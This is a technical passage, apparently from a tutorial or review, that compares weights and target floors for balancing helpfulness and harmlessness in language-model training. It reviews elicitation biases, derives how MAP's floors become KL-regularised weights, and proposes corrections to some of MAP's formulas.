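The simplest procedure is direct rating, in which the developer states how important each value is. If the developer calls harmlessness twice as important as helpfulness and uses weights of 2 and 1, E scores highest with 260, followed by F with 251 and G with 200.

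Swing weighting asks about specific changes instead. The developer imagines a model with the worst score on both values (20 and 85) and decides which improvement matters more: raising helpfulness from 20 to 90, or harmlessness from 85 to 90. The better improvement gets 100 points, and the other gets a number relative to that. Edwards and Barron (1994), in *SMARTS and SMARTER*, made such swings part of a simple weighting method. If the developer gives helpfulness 100 and harmlessness 50, the weights per point are

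- helpfulness: 100/70 ≈ 1.43
- harmlessness: 50/5 = 10

A point of harmlessness is therefore worth seven points of helpfulness. With weights of 7 and 1, E scores 685, F 691 and G 650, so F ranks first. The same person can consistently give both answers, because harmlessness can matter twice as much as helpfulness in general while 5 points of it are worth only half as much as 70 points of helpfulness. Parnell and Trainor (2009) report that many analysts nevertheless set weights by importance alone. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, call it meaningless to ask about importance alone and refuse to answer such questions themselves.

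In the trade-off procedure that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published in 1976, the developer compares models instead of stating weights. The developer starts with two models whose helpfulness is 20, one with a harmlessness of 90 and the other 85, and raises the second model's helpfulness until the two seem equally good. If that happens at 55, then 35 points of helpfulness are worth 5 points of harmlessness, which again gives a rate of 7.

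This calculation assumes that every point of helpfulness is worth the same. If the first points matter more, the analyst starts by finding the level halfway in value between 20 and 90. If that level is 40, a developer values the harmlessness swing at half the helpfulness swing when they find the two models equally good at a helpfulness of 40, instead of 55.

### Weights that ignore the range

When the range of a value shrinks, the weight on its swing should shrink in proportion, so that each point keeps its worth. Experimenters test this by asking for weights under different ranges. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, compares the results with an index that von Nitzsch and Weber devised:

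index = (new ratio − old ratio) / (required new ratio − old ratio)

Each ratio divides the weight on one attribute by the weight on all the others. The index is 0 if people ignore the range and 1 if they adjust fully for it.

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested two methods and found that people adjusted their weights too little to the attribute ranges with both. According to Monat, their index of adjustment ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments with three methods. Direct ratings hardly responded to the range, while swing weights and trade-offs responded clearly but still too little.

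An example shows how much this matters. Suppose that both values first range from 20 to 90, and the developer weights them equally, so a point of each is worth the same. Then harmlessness narrows to between 85 and 90. The ratio of the swing weights should fall from 1 to 5/70, or about 0.07. If the developer adjusted only as much as the people in Fischer's experiments, the exchange rates would be:

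| Way of asking | Fischer's index | Points of helpfulness per point of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct importance | 0.12 | 12.4 |
| Swing | 0.62 | 5.9 |
| Trade-off | 0.63 to 0.78 | 5.8 to 3.9 |
| Full adjustment | 1 | 1 |

Even the best method makes harmlessness count almost four times as much as the developer intended. This is an extreme example, because the range shrinks to a fourteenth of its former size.

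Monat draws a different lesson from the same experiments. People seem to hold stable views about importance, so analysts should let them state those views and set the ends of each scale at levels people would rate 0 and 10 from wider experience. In Monat's car example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars priced between $15,900 and $16,100. If the price scale covers only that range, the cheapest car wins, although it is no better than the others on anything else. Fixed scales avoid this kind of error. In Monat's three experiments, they did better than swing weighting twice and equally well once. But von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than weights for stated ranges. Fixed scales also require experience with what is being rated, and few people have that experience with reward-model scores.

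### Pairwise ratios and rank reversal

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), developed by the mathematician Thomas Saaty, asks people to compare attributes in pairs. For each pair, they choose a number from 1 to 9, or a phrase that stands for a number, and the method computes weights from all the comparisons.

Phrases such as "strongly more important" are less precise than they look. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) describes experiments that changed the number each phrase stood for. "Strongly more important" stood for a ratio of 5 on the usual scale and 2.33 on an alternative one, but people chose it about equally often (22% and 18% of the time). With two values, the phrase gives the favoured one a weight of 0.83 on the first scale and 0.70 on the second.

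The AHP is best known for a dispute over rank reversal, which Aires and Ferreira (2018), in *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, trace to a series of articles from the 1980s. In its original form, the method converts each option's score into a share of the total for all options. Take models A (90, 20) and C (20, 90), with weights of 0.55 on helpfulness and 0.45 on harmlessness:

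- A: 0.55 · 90/110 + 0.45 · 20/110 = 0.53
- C: 0.55 · 20/110 + 0.45 · 90/110 = 0.47

A wins. Adding an exact copy of A changes the totals to 200 and 130:

- A and its copy: 0.55 · 90/200 + 0.45 · 20/130 = 0.32 each
- C: 0.55 · 20/200 + 0.45 · 90/130 = 0.37

Now C wins, although nobody's judgments have changed. Dyer's *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1990) calls such rankings arbitrary. The method assumes that people can set weights without considering the options, but the units those weights apply to depend on which options are listed.

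Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, reply that reversals can be reasonable. In their example, a woman slightly prefers one of two hats, but buys the other when the shop finds a second copy of her favorite, because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat. They also offer an "ideal mode", which divides each score by the best score in the original set. A then gets 0.65 and C 0.57, with or without the copy. A duplicate of a language model doesn't make the original less useful, so a developer who uses the AHP should choose the ideal mode.

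### Starting points and split values

The starting number also affects the weights people give. The SMART method gives the least important attribute 10 points and asks people to work upward, while the swing weighting method gives the most important attribute 100 points and asks them to work downward. In Pöyhönen's example, a person rates four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70 in SMART but 70, 80, 90 and 100 in swing weighting. The ranking is the same, but the top attribute counts seven times as much as the bottom one in SMART and only 1.4 times as much in swing weighting. Pöyhönen concludes that people mostly express a ranking, even though the methods treat their numbers as ratios.

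Trade-off questions also give people a starting point, though a less obvious one. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) asked 336 people about apartments that differed in rent, commuting distance and distance to shops. In one version, people improved the most important attribute from its worst level until the improvement was worth as much to them as a full swing in another attribute, from its worst level to its best. In the reverse version, they improved each of the other attributes until the improvement matched a full swing in the least important one. People who stop adjusting too soon undervalue the swing they are trying to match.

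In the first version, the average weights on the most important, middle and least important attributes were 0.592, 0.272 and 0.135. In the second, they were 0.553, 0.331 and 0.116. The top attribute therefore counted 2.2 times as much as the middle one in the first version and 1.7 times as much in the second. The averages changed modestly, but one person's weight on the middle attribute differed by 0.66 between versions.

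Combining both sets of answers gave weights of 0.581, 0.299 and 0.116, which Sun and colleagues see as evidence that the combination reduces bias. But a compromise between two sets of answers will usually fall between them, and there are no known true weights to compare it with. The questions were also hard, and Sun and colleagues excluded 68 of the 404 people who finished for giving answers outside the allowed range or identical answers to questions about different levels.

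Dividing a value into parts tends to raise its total weight, an effect called splitting bias that Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) studied in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes that this happens because people start with equal weights and adjust them too little. Suppose a developer wants equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, but the form divides harmlessness into privacy, offensive language and dangerous advice. Equal weights on the four items give helpfulness 0.25, and a developer who moves only halfway toward 0.5 stops at 0.375, leaving 0.625 for harmlessness.

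The size of the effect varies from person to person. In one comparison that Pöyhönen describes, people gave an objective an average weight of about 0.5 when they weighted it as a whole, but the weights for its four parts added up to 0.64. One of these people gave nearly the same weight both ways.

Some methods create the bias even when the person makes no error. In SMARTER, the other method in Edwards and Barron's title, the person only ranks the values, and a formula turns the ranking into weights. Two values get 0.75 and 0.25, and three get 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. If harmlessness ranks second of two and the developer splits it into two values, its total weight rises from 0.25 to 0.39.

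Splitting affects targets differently, by making them stricter. A model that scores 60, 60 and 30 on the three parts of harmlessness averages 50, which meets a floor of 45 for harmlessness as a whole, but it fails if each part has its own floor of 45. The developer should therefore split a target only if a good score on one part can't make up for a bad score on another.

### Learning weights from choices

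A developer can also infer weights from choices between pairs of options. Suppose one point of harmlessness is worth r points of helpfulness. Someone who prefers F to E gives up 15 points of helpfulness for 3 of harmlessness, so r is above 5. If they also prefer F to G, they value 55 points of helpfulness more than 2 of harmlessness, so r is below 27.5. The developer can then ask them to choose between (90, 85) and (40, 90), which tests whether r is above or below 10.

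People sometimes contradict themselves, so the usual approach is to fit weights that make their answers as probable as possible. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a weighted sum in place of a learned score.

Fitting can produce weights even when no weighted sum matches a person's preferences. For example, someone may consistently prefer B (50, 50) to both A (90, 20) and C (20, 90), but no weighted sum ranks B above both, because B is an unsupported point. A developer should check which choices the fitted weights get wrong. If people keep choosing balanced options that the weights rank lower, the weighted sum is the wrong formula, and collecting more answers won't fix it.

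Choices also depend on the range of options shown. In a laboratory experiment on shopping, *Range Dependent Attribute Weighting Consumer Choice* (2022) found that price increases that widened the range of prices led to more purchases. The estimates suggest that such effects can raise what the average participant is willing to pay by about 17%. As with range insensitivity in stated weights, a given difference counts for less within a wider range. The pairs in a survey should therefore cover roughly the range of scores the developer expects to choose from.

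### Where a target can come from

Some targets come from outside standards, such as a law, a contract or human performance. If trained nurses get 2% of a set of dosage questions wrong, a developer could cap an AI medical assistant's error rate on the same questions at 2%. Such a target is easy to explain and doesn't depend on what the current model can do. But an outside standard may be too lax for a system that answers far more questions than any nurse, and few standards are stated in a reward model's units.

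A developer can set a target as a percentile of the model's current scores, whatever units they use. MAP, a training method described in the next section, uses percentile targets. For example, the developer could collect 1,000 responses from the base model and set the floor at the 80th percentile, the score that the best 200 exceed. If that floor is 1.6 and someone multiplies every score by 10 and adds 5, the floor becomes 21 and the same 200 responses pass. But a percentile isn't tied to what is acceptable. The median is a poor floor for harmlessness if half the base model's responses are unsafe, and the 80th percentile may require unnecessary caution if nearly all are safe.

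People can supply that link by judging actual responses. The developer sorts responses by score, has people mark each one acceptable or not, and looks for the score at which enough of them pass. The results might be:

| Harmlessness score | Judged acceptable |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 40% |
| 1 to 2 | 70% |
| 2 to 3 | 90% |
| 3 to 4 | 97% |

The floor is 3 if at least 95% of responses should be acceptable in every band above it, and 2 if 90% is enough. The developer still has to choose a percentage, but it is easier to understand than a raw score. Peng and colleagues use safe and unsafe labels in a similar way during training.

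This method needs many judgments when the standard is high. With 100 responses in the top band, an observed rate of 97% has a margin of error of more than 3 percentage points, so the true rate could be below 95%. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes about 300 responses.

### Errors in targets

People setting a target often start from what they already have. Morton and Fasolo describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people choosing between two new jobs gave more weight to what they stood to lose from their current one. Job X had a shorter commute and job Y had more social contact. 70% chose X when their current job had a very short commute but little contact, and only 33% did when it had a long commute and a lot of contact.

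The experiment was about choices, not targets, but the same tendency would affect a developer who sets floors. A developer whose current model is A might insist on a helpfulness of at least 80, while one who starts with C might insist on a harmlessness of at least 80. If both work for the same company and serve the same users, their floors differ only because they started with different models.

*Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* comes closer to testing targets, because people had to name levels on a scale. It asked 320 people for the level halfway in value between two others, and the analyst's starting point shifted their answers. Using an opposite starting point, or none, reduced the effect. A developer can apply the same remedy by asking some people to lower a floor from a very high level and others to raise it from a very low one. If the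 two groups' answers are far apart, the number isn't yet a settled judgment.

Anchors matter most when people know little about the scale. Sun and colleagues cite a study in which people estimated the length of the Mississippi River. Those who first read that it was more than 200 miles long estimated about 700 miles on average, while those who read that it was less than 20,000 estimated about 10,000. Asking "Should the floor be above 3?" could similarly influence someone who has never seen a reward-model score.

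When units mean nothing to people, they may rely on the range they are shown. Monat describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron. In five of them, the range did not affect the weights. The exception used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which people could not relate to anything they knew. Relying on the range makes sense in that case, but a chart running from −5 to 5 may then produce a different floor from one running from 0 to 5. Mixing familiar and unfamiliar units adds another bias. Yeung and Soman (2005), in *Attribute Evaluability and the Range Effect*, found that wide ranges shift preferences toward options that do well on the attribute that is easier to judge. Response length, for example, is easier to judge than a harmlessness score.

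Familiar units don't always help. Morton and Fasolo report that people would pay similar amounts to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 wildfowl. Failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 may also feel alike, although with ten million responses a day the first means 10,000 failures a day and the second means 100. Stating a target as an expected number of failures makes the difference easier to see.

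Targets can also be unrealistically high. A developer who considers one value at a time has no reason to choose a modest target, because the loss falls on the other value. Lack of experience may make this worse. When Monat asked people for the best and worst levels they could think of for guitars and televisions, 21 of 30 responses from people unfamiliar with the product drew on what they imagined must exist or could be built, compared with 3 of 26 from people quite familiar with it. Monat asked about the ends of a scale rather than targets, but a developer new to a value measure may set targets in the same way. This is a problem because high targets can turn goal programming back into a weighted sum.

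### Which question is easier to answer well

A developer can choose weights without knowing what models can achieve, and can apply a rate such as 7 to 1 to any set of models. But choosing weights requires comparing unlike things, and the developer can't tell from the weights alone which model will score highest. A target describes the desired result directly, but setting one requires a meaningful scale and some idea of what is achievable.

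How much a mistake matters depends on the options. Suppose the developer's true rate is 7, which makes F the best of the three new models. Any rate between 5 and 27.5 selects F. If the developer wrongly uses 2, they choose E, which is worse than F by the equivalent of only 6 points of helpfulness. If the developer instead sets a floor on harmlessness and maximizes helpfulness, any floor above 85 and up to 88 selects F. But a floor of 89 selects G, which is worse than F by the equivalent of 41 points. A developer who doesn't know how quickly helpfulness falls when harmlessness rises above 88 could easily choose 89.

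Targets are safer for a developer who wants B from the original four candidates. No weights select B, but any common floor above 20 and up to 50 rejects A and C and leaves B as the best remaining model. The developer can therefore misjudge the floor by many points and still get B.

The experiments on weighting compare only different ways of asking for weights, so they can't show whether people give weights or targets more accurately. It is better to choose the question based on the measure. People understand the units of a failure rate or a word limit, and there is often an outside standard for it, so it makes sense to ask for a target. When a reward-model score has neither familiar units nor an outside standard, people can compare actual responses more easily than they can name a number. Asking which responses are acceptable then gives a floor, and asking which of two acceptable responses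 is better gives an exchange rate above it.

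## How a target becomes a weight when a language model is trained

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response, which a floor on an average doesn't provide. Wang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *MAP*, turn floors into such a score. The developer sets a floor for the average of each value measure, and the method looks for the model that meets every floor while staying as close as possible to the base model:

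minimize KL(p ‖ p₀) so that the average of rᵢ under p is at least cᵢ, for every value i

Here p₀ is the base model, p is the trained model, rᵢ is a value measure and cᵢ is its floor. The model gets no reward for going above a floor. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) had posed a similar problem with exact targets rather than floors. In its example, every text must be about sports and half must mention a female character. Staying close to the base model keeps the text fluent.

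### From floors to a weighted sum

Take a single prompt with possible responses y. The standard way to handle the floors is to add a penalty for each one, at a rate λᵢ ≥ 0 per missing point, and a term with a multiplier η that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1:

Σ p(y) · ln[p(y)/p₀(y)] + Σᵢ λᵢ · (cᵢ − Σ p(y) · rᵢ(y)) + η · (Σ p(y) − 1)

At the minimum, a small change in any p(y) makes no difference, so the derivative is zero:

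ln[p(y)/p₀(y)] + 1 − Σᵢ λᵢ · rᵢ(y) + η = 0

Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = p₀(y) · e^(λ₁r₁(y) + λ₂r₂(y) + …) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The exponent is a weighted sum of the value measures, and the multipliers λᵢ are its weights.

The usual training objective, with reward R and a KL penalty of β, has the solution p₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z. The two solutions are the same if R is β times the weighted sum. A developer who trains with β = 0.1 and a weight of 0.2 on harmlessness has therefore set λ = 0.2/0.1 = 2 and implicitly chosen a target.

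To find the weights for given floors, MAP maximizes a second function, called the dual:

g(λ) = Σᵢ λᵢ · cᵢ − ln Z(λ)

The dual's slope with respect to λᵢ is cᵢ minus the average of rᵢ under the model with weights λ. The search therefore raises λᵢ while that average is below the floor cᵢ and lowers it, but never below zero, while the average is above the floor. It ends when every floor is either met exactly or has a weight of zero. The dual has a single peak, so the search can't get stuck at a wrong answer.

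The search needs only responses from the base model and their scores. Wang and colleagues use 2,000 sampled responses, and solving for the weights takes about a second, whatever the size of the model. The weights then stay fixed during training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) also solve for the weights first and train once, in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. They describe methods that alternate between updating the model and updating the weights as needing a lot of computation and often being unstable.

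### The price of a higher target

Suppose a good answer scores 1, a bad one scores 0, and the base model gives a good answer half the time. With weight λ, the share of good answers becomes

0.5 · e^λ / (0.5 · e^λ + 0.5) = e^λ / (e^λ + 1)

A target of 0.8 requires e^λ = 4, so λ = ln 4, or about 1.39. The search described above would find the same number. At λ = 1 the share is 0.73, so the weight has to rise, and at λ = 2 it is 0.88, so the weight has to fall. Here are the results for higher targets, with the KL divergence in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

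| Target share of good answers | λ | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.64 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.69 |

The weight is also the rate at which the KL divergence grows as the target rises. Raising the target from 0.80 to 0.81 adds about 0.014 nats, roughly 0.01 times the weight of 1.39. Economists call such a rate a shadow price, meaning how much worse the best achievable result gets when a requirement is tightened by one unit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use the term for the weight on harmfulness in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, and *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes its multipliers as the sensitivity of the objective to the thresholds.

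Raising the target from 0.99 to 1 adds 0.056 nats, four times as much as raising it from 0.80 to 0.81. The total stays finite, because removing the bad half of the answers only makes each good answer twice as likely. But no finite weight removes the bad answers completely, so a search for the weight would never end. Khalifa and colleagues had this problem when they required every text to have some property, and they report that capping the weight gives a good approximation.

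If the base model's scores follow a bell curve, the weight and KL divergence for each of MAP's percentile targets are easy to calculate. Multiplying the probabilities by e^(λr) moves the whole curve up by λσ², where σ is the standard deviation. The 80th percentile is 0.84σ above the mean, so λ is 0.84/σ. The KL divergence is 0.84²/2, or 0.35 nats, whatever units the scores are in. It is 0.03 nats for the 60th percentile, 0.82 for the 90th and 2.7 for the 99th. Percentiles don't work for yes-or-no scores. In the example above, the base model's 80th percentile is 1, and raising the average score to 1 would take an infinite weight.

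The KL divergence needed to meet one target also depends on the other targets. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness both have to reach their 80th percentile. If the two scores are uncorrelated, this requires 0.71 nats, twice as much as for one target. It requires 1.42 nats if the correlation is −0.5, and only 0.47 if it is +0.5.

Wang and colleagues found large effects of this kind with Llama2-7B-chat, a model from Meta. When only helpfulness had to reach its 80th percentile, its weight was 0.69. When humor and harmlessness also had to reach their 80th percentiles, and three measures of text quality had to stay at their old levels, the weight on helpfulness was 2.43, about 3.5 times as high, even though its target was the same.

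The ratio of two shadow prices is an exchange rate that the developer can check. In the same run, the weight on harmlessness was 2.92, so one more point of harmlessness traded for 2.92/2.43, or about 1.2, points of helpfulness. A developer who thinks a point of harmlessness is worth less than that should lower the harmlessness floor a little and raise the helpfulness floor.

### What stays fixed when the base model changes

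For a given base model, each target in the example corresponds to one weight, so it makes no difference which one the developer writes down. It does make a difference when the base model changes. Suppose a developer wants 90% good answers, finds that λ = 2.20 achieves this, and later applies either the target or the weight to other base models:

| Base model's share of good answers | λ needed for a target of 0.9 | Share of good answers if λ stays at 2.20 |
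|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.58 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.973 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.994 |

A target fixes the outcome, however much has to be given up to reach it. A weight instead fixes how much better the answers must get to justify a given move away from the base model. With the same weight, training therefore produces more good answers when they require only a small move, and fewer when they require a large one.

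If a "good answer" is one that follows the company's formatting rules, 90% may be enough, and moving a better base model further to reach 97.3% would be a waste. If it is one that contains no dangerous advice, the developer would presumably want 97.3%, but a target kept from the weaker model stops at 90%. With the worst base model in the table, however, the fixed weight leaves dangerous advice in 31% of answers, while the target still requires 90% of answers to be good. So a developer who knows the lowest acceptable level should set a target and review it when the base model improves, and one who knows how much an extra percentage point is worth should set a weight.

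The effect of a weight also depends on β. Halving β doubles every λ, which in the original example would raise the share of good answers from 80% to 94% without changing the stated weights. A target needs no β, because MAP calculates λ directly.

### Whether weights can reach every efficient balance

Wang and colleagues write that weighted sums of the value measures are enough to reach the whole Pareto front, whereas no weighted sum selects model B. The cases differ because MAP sets its floors on averages and can choose any probability distribution over responses, including mixtures like the coin toss between A and C. A mixture of two models is also never further from the base model than the average of the two models' distances from it, so the front doesn't curve inward.

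A drawback of this result is that balanced responses get no special protection, and a developer who raises the floors to get more of them can end up with fewer. Suppose a base model gives responses A, B and C a third of the time each, and they score (90, 20), (50, 50) and (20, 90) on two values. The average score on each value is 53.3. A floor of 54 on both averages reduces B's share to 20%, and a floor of 55 eliminates B, because only an even mixture of A and C averages 55 on both values.

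The remedy, as with the aspiration sets of Dima and colleagues, is to add a measure that scores each response before averaging. If this measure is the lower of a response's two scores, B gets 50 and A and C each get 20. Requiring the measure to average at least 45 raises B's share to 83%, with a weight of about 0.077 per point. A weighted sum can therefore produce balanced responses, as long as one of its terms measures balance.

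A similar result holds for agents that act over many steps. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that weights and floors "trace the same Pareto front" if the rewards are bounded and some policy exceeds all the floors. Their proof also mixes policies. They add that the relation between a floor and its weight is not simple, and that stating the floors is often much easier.

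Real training searches over the parameters of one neural network rather than over all distributions. Paternain and colleagues show that this restriction makes little difference if the network can closely approximate any policy. But *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that the problem can become non-convex when a network's parameters define the model, so the front may have dents again. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) notes that a dual method can estimate the best attainable objective well and still return a model that violates the constraints.

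One theorem in *MAP* is too broad. It states that training on arbitrary rewards can reach the same set of average levels as training on weighted sums with nonnegative weights. The reward R = −r is a counterexample. With β = 1, it lowers the share of good answers in the example from 50% to 27%, but no nonnegative weight brings the share below 50%. Setting a floor of 27% doesn't change the base model either, because its share is already 50%.

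A weaker claim is true, and it is all a developer needs. If the floors are set at any model's average scores on each value, MAP's solution scores at least as well as that model on every value and is at least as close to the base model, because it is the closest model that meets those floors.

### Corrections to MAP's formulas

Two other formulas in the paper need correcting before anyone uses them to set weights. One gives the rate at which the weights change with the targets as −V⁻¹, where V is the covariance matrix of the value measures under the trained model, but the sign should be positive. By the covariance law, a small increase in a weight raises the average of its measure by that increase times the variance, so a higher floor takes a larger weight. At a target of 0.8 in the example, the variance is 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16, so λ should rise by about 0.01/0.16 = 0.0625 when the target rises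 to 0.81. It actually rises by 0.064, from 1.386 to 1.450. The paper's proof gives the positive sign, so the error seems to be only in the statement of the result.

The sign matters because Wang and colleagues suggest using the formula to check whether a slightly higher target would make some weight negative. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.5. Raising the helpfulness floor by 0.1 then raises the weight on helpfulness by 0.13. It also raises the weight on harmlessness by 0.07, because harmlessness needs more weight to stay at the same level. With the wrong sign, both weights would appear to fall.

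The other error has larger consequences. A language model responds to many prompts, and training can change the responses but not how often users send each prompt. Every prompt x therefore has its own rescaling factor Zₓ. The dual should subtract the average of their logarithms, but MAP subtracts the logarithm of their average:

- MAP: g(λ) = Σᵢ λᵢ · cᵢ − ln(average of Zₓ)
- corrected: g(λ) = Σᵢ λᵢ · cᵢ − average of ln Zₓ

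*MAP* leaves the prompt out of its proof "for notational simplicity" and says that the general case is no harder. Huang and colleagues keep the prompt and arrive at the average of logarithms, as do Chittepu and colleagues. The texts in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments have no prompts, so the problem doesn't arise there.

Suppose users send an easy prompt and a hard prompt equally often, and the base model gives a good answer to 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. It gives good answers half the time overall, and the target is again 80%. MAP's formula gives λ = 1.39, as before. But with that weight the model gives good answers to 97% of the easy prompts and 31% of the hard ones, for an average of 64%. The correct weight is 2.64, which gives 99% and 61%, for an average of 80%. MAP's formula is wrong here because it in effect assumes that training can also make the easy prompt more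 common.

MAP's formula can return a weight for a target that is impossible to reach. If the base model always answers half of the prompts well and never answers the others well, no reweighting of its responses can raise the share of good answers above 50%. For a target of 80%, the formula still returns a weight of 1.39.

Correcting this takes more data. MAP scores one response for each sampled prompt, and with a single response the logarithm and the exponential cancel, which leaves nothing to estimate the weight from. Huang and colleagues drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Chittepu and colleagues also sampled several responses per prompt. They used two models with about 3 billion parameters each to test a weight calculated with the average of logarithms. In the test, they drew several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the best weighted score. With the calculated weight,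 average harm was right at the limit they had set. Smaller weights led to harm above the limit, and larger ones met the limit but made responses less helpful than necessary.

Developers who can't load all their reward models into memory at once can train for one value at a time. *MAP* also claims that cycling through the values repeatedly leads to the same model as training for all of them together. In its experiment, one round did worse than joint training and five rounds came close to matching it. The claim isn't true in general for floors, because each round can only raise a weight.

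For example, suppose two measures follow bell curves with a correlation of +0.5, and each has a target at its 80th percentile. Training for the first value alone uses a weight of 0.84/σ, and the second then needs only 0.42/σ. Both targets are now met, so training stops, with a divergence of 0.62 nats from the original model. Training for both values together would use a weight of 0.56/σ for each and reduce the divergence to 0.47 nats. A developer who trains in rounds should therefore let later rounds lower the earlier weights.

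### How close trained models came to their targets

Wang and colleagues tested MAP on OPT-1.3B, a small language model from 2022, with prompts from a dataset about harmlessness. They measured six values: humor, helpfulness, harmlessness, diversity of wording, coherence, and a perplexity score that is higher when the text is more predictable. The floors were percentiles of the base model's scores for the first three values and its average scores for the other three.

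They applied the weights in two ways. The sampling method draws 16 responses from the base model and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(weighted sum). The fine-tuning method trains the model on the weighted sum with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The averages for floors at the 50th, 60th and 70th percentiles were:

| Value | Base model | Sampling (50th, 60th, 70th) | Fine-tuning (50th, 60th, 70th) |
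|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 2.07 | 2.44, 2.48, 2.49 | 2.20, 2.47, 2.17 |
| Helpfulness | −1.47 | −1.38, −1.33, −1.29 | −1.80, −2.26, −2.28 |
| Harmlessness | 0.25 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.66 | 0.66, 0.50, 0.97 |
| Diversity | 0.88 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.86, 0.89, 0.82 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.45 | 0.41, 0.26, 0.10 |
| Perplexity score | −3.34 | −3.17, −3.15, −3.14 | −2.80, −3.49, −5.04 |

With sampling, the results rose as the targets rose, and the three text-quality measures never fell below their floors. The fine-tuned models missed seven of their nine text-quality floors, some by a wide margin, and became less helpful as the helpfulness target rose.

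The size of the weights may explain part of this. When only one value had a target, at the 80th percentile, fine-tuning worked about as well as sampling for helpfulness (weight 0.72) and harmlessness (1.27). The weight for humor was 16.44, which multiplies the odds of a response by about 14 million for each extra point of humor. Fine-tuning with that weight left humor almost unchanged, at 2.08, and lowered coherence from 0.43 to 0.09. The humor target was probably close to the maximum, because sampling never raised average humor above 2.52. Weights grow very large near the maximum, as they did for a target of 0.99 in the worked example.

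PPO may also fail to find the best model for a given weight. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest average reward any model can reach at each KL divergence. In safety and summarization tasks, models trained with PPO or GRPO stayed well below that limit, even after an extensive search for good training settings. Drawing N responses and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to the limit. MAP calculates its weights for a model at the limit, so a PPO-trained model that falls short of it can miss its targets even if the weights are correct.

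Sampling can't follow very large weights, because choosing one of 16 responses can make a response at most 16 times as likely as under the base model. With Llama2-7B-chat, which was too large for the researchers to fine-tune, average helpfulness reached −0.39 when it was the only value with an 80th-percentile target, but only −0.93 when humor and harmlessness also had 80th-percentile targets. It was slightly higher, at −0.87, with the lower 70th-percentile targets.

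A second task, continuing film reviews with OPT-1.3B, used positiveness instead of humor. As the targets rose from the 50th to the 80th percentile, harmlessness in the fine-tuned models fell from 0.49 to 0.24, compared with 0.58 in the base model. With sampling, it stayed between 0.57 and 0.74. Harmlessness reached 1.21 with sampling when it alone had an 80th-percentile target, so here too sampling could not meet the combined targets.

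In the conversation task, MAP's search rejected 80th-percentile targets on humor, helpfulness and harmlessness for OPT-1.3B but accepted them for Llama2-7B-chat. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's greater flexibility. But each model's percentiles come from its own scores, so the difference may reflect only how those scores are distributed.

Fine-tuning can still be worthwhile because it takes less time when many responses are needed. Generating 2,000 responses with OPT-1.3B and all six values took 107 minutes with sampling and 30 with fine-tuning, including the training. For 100 responses, sampling took 4 minutes and fine-tuning 27. In a test with Llama2-7B-chat, drawing 8 responses per prompt instead of 16 gave nearly the same results in about two thirds of the time. With either method, developers should measure the averages afterwards on new prompts and raise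 the weight of any value still below its floor.

### The comparison with random weights

Wang and colleagues also compared MAP with weights chosen at random, counting how many of the resulting models improved on OPT-1.3B in both helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Method | Share of models better on both averages |
|---|---|
| MAP, sampling | 55% |
| MAP, fine-tuning | 52% |
| Random weights, sampling | 21% |
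| Random weights, fine-tuning | 35% |

They also tested direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. When they trained models on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, 27% or 9% of the models improved on both values, depending on how strongly training kept them close to the base model. When they instead averaged the parameters of models each trained for one value, 45% or 36% of the resulting models improved on both.

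The comparison favours MAP because only its weights were filtered. The researchers drew random targets above the base model's level on both values, kept those that MAP's search accepted, and used the corresponding weights. The random weights were unfiltered, so some strongly favoured one value at the expense of the other. A developer could filter random weights too, by using the base model's scored responses to predict the averages for each set of weights and discarding any set predicted to lower either value. Both groups of models were trained or sampled with weighted sums, so the comparison measures the benefit of choosing weights using such predictions. It doesn't test whether target-based training is better than a well-chosen weighted sum.

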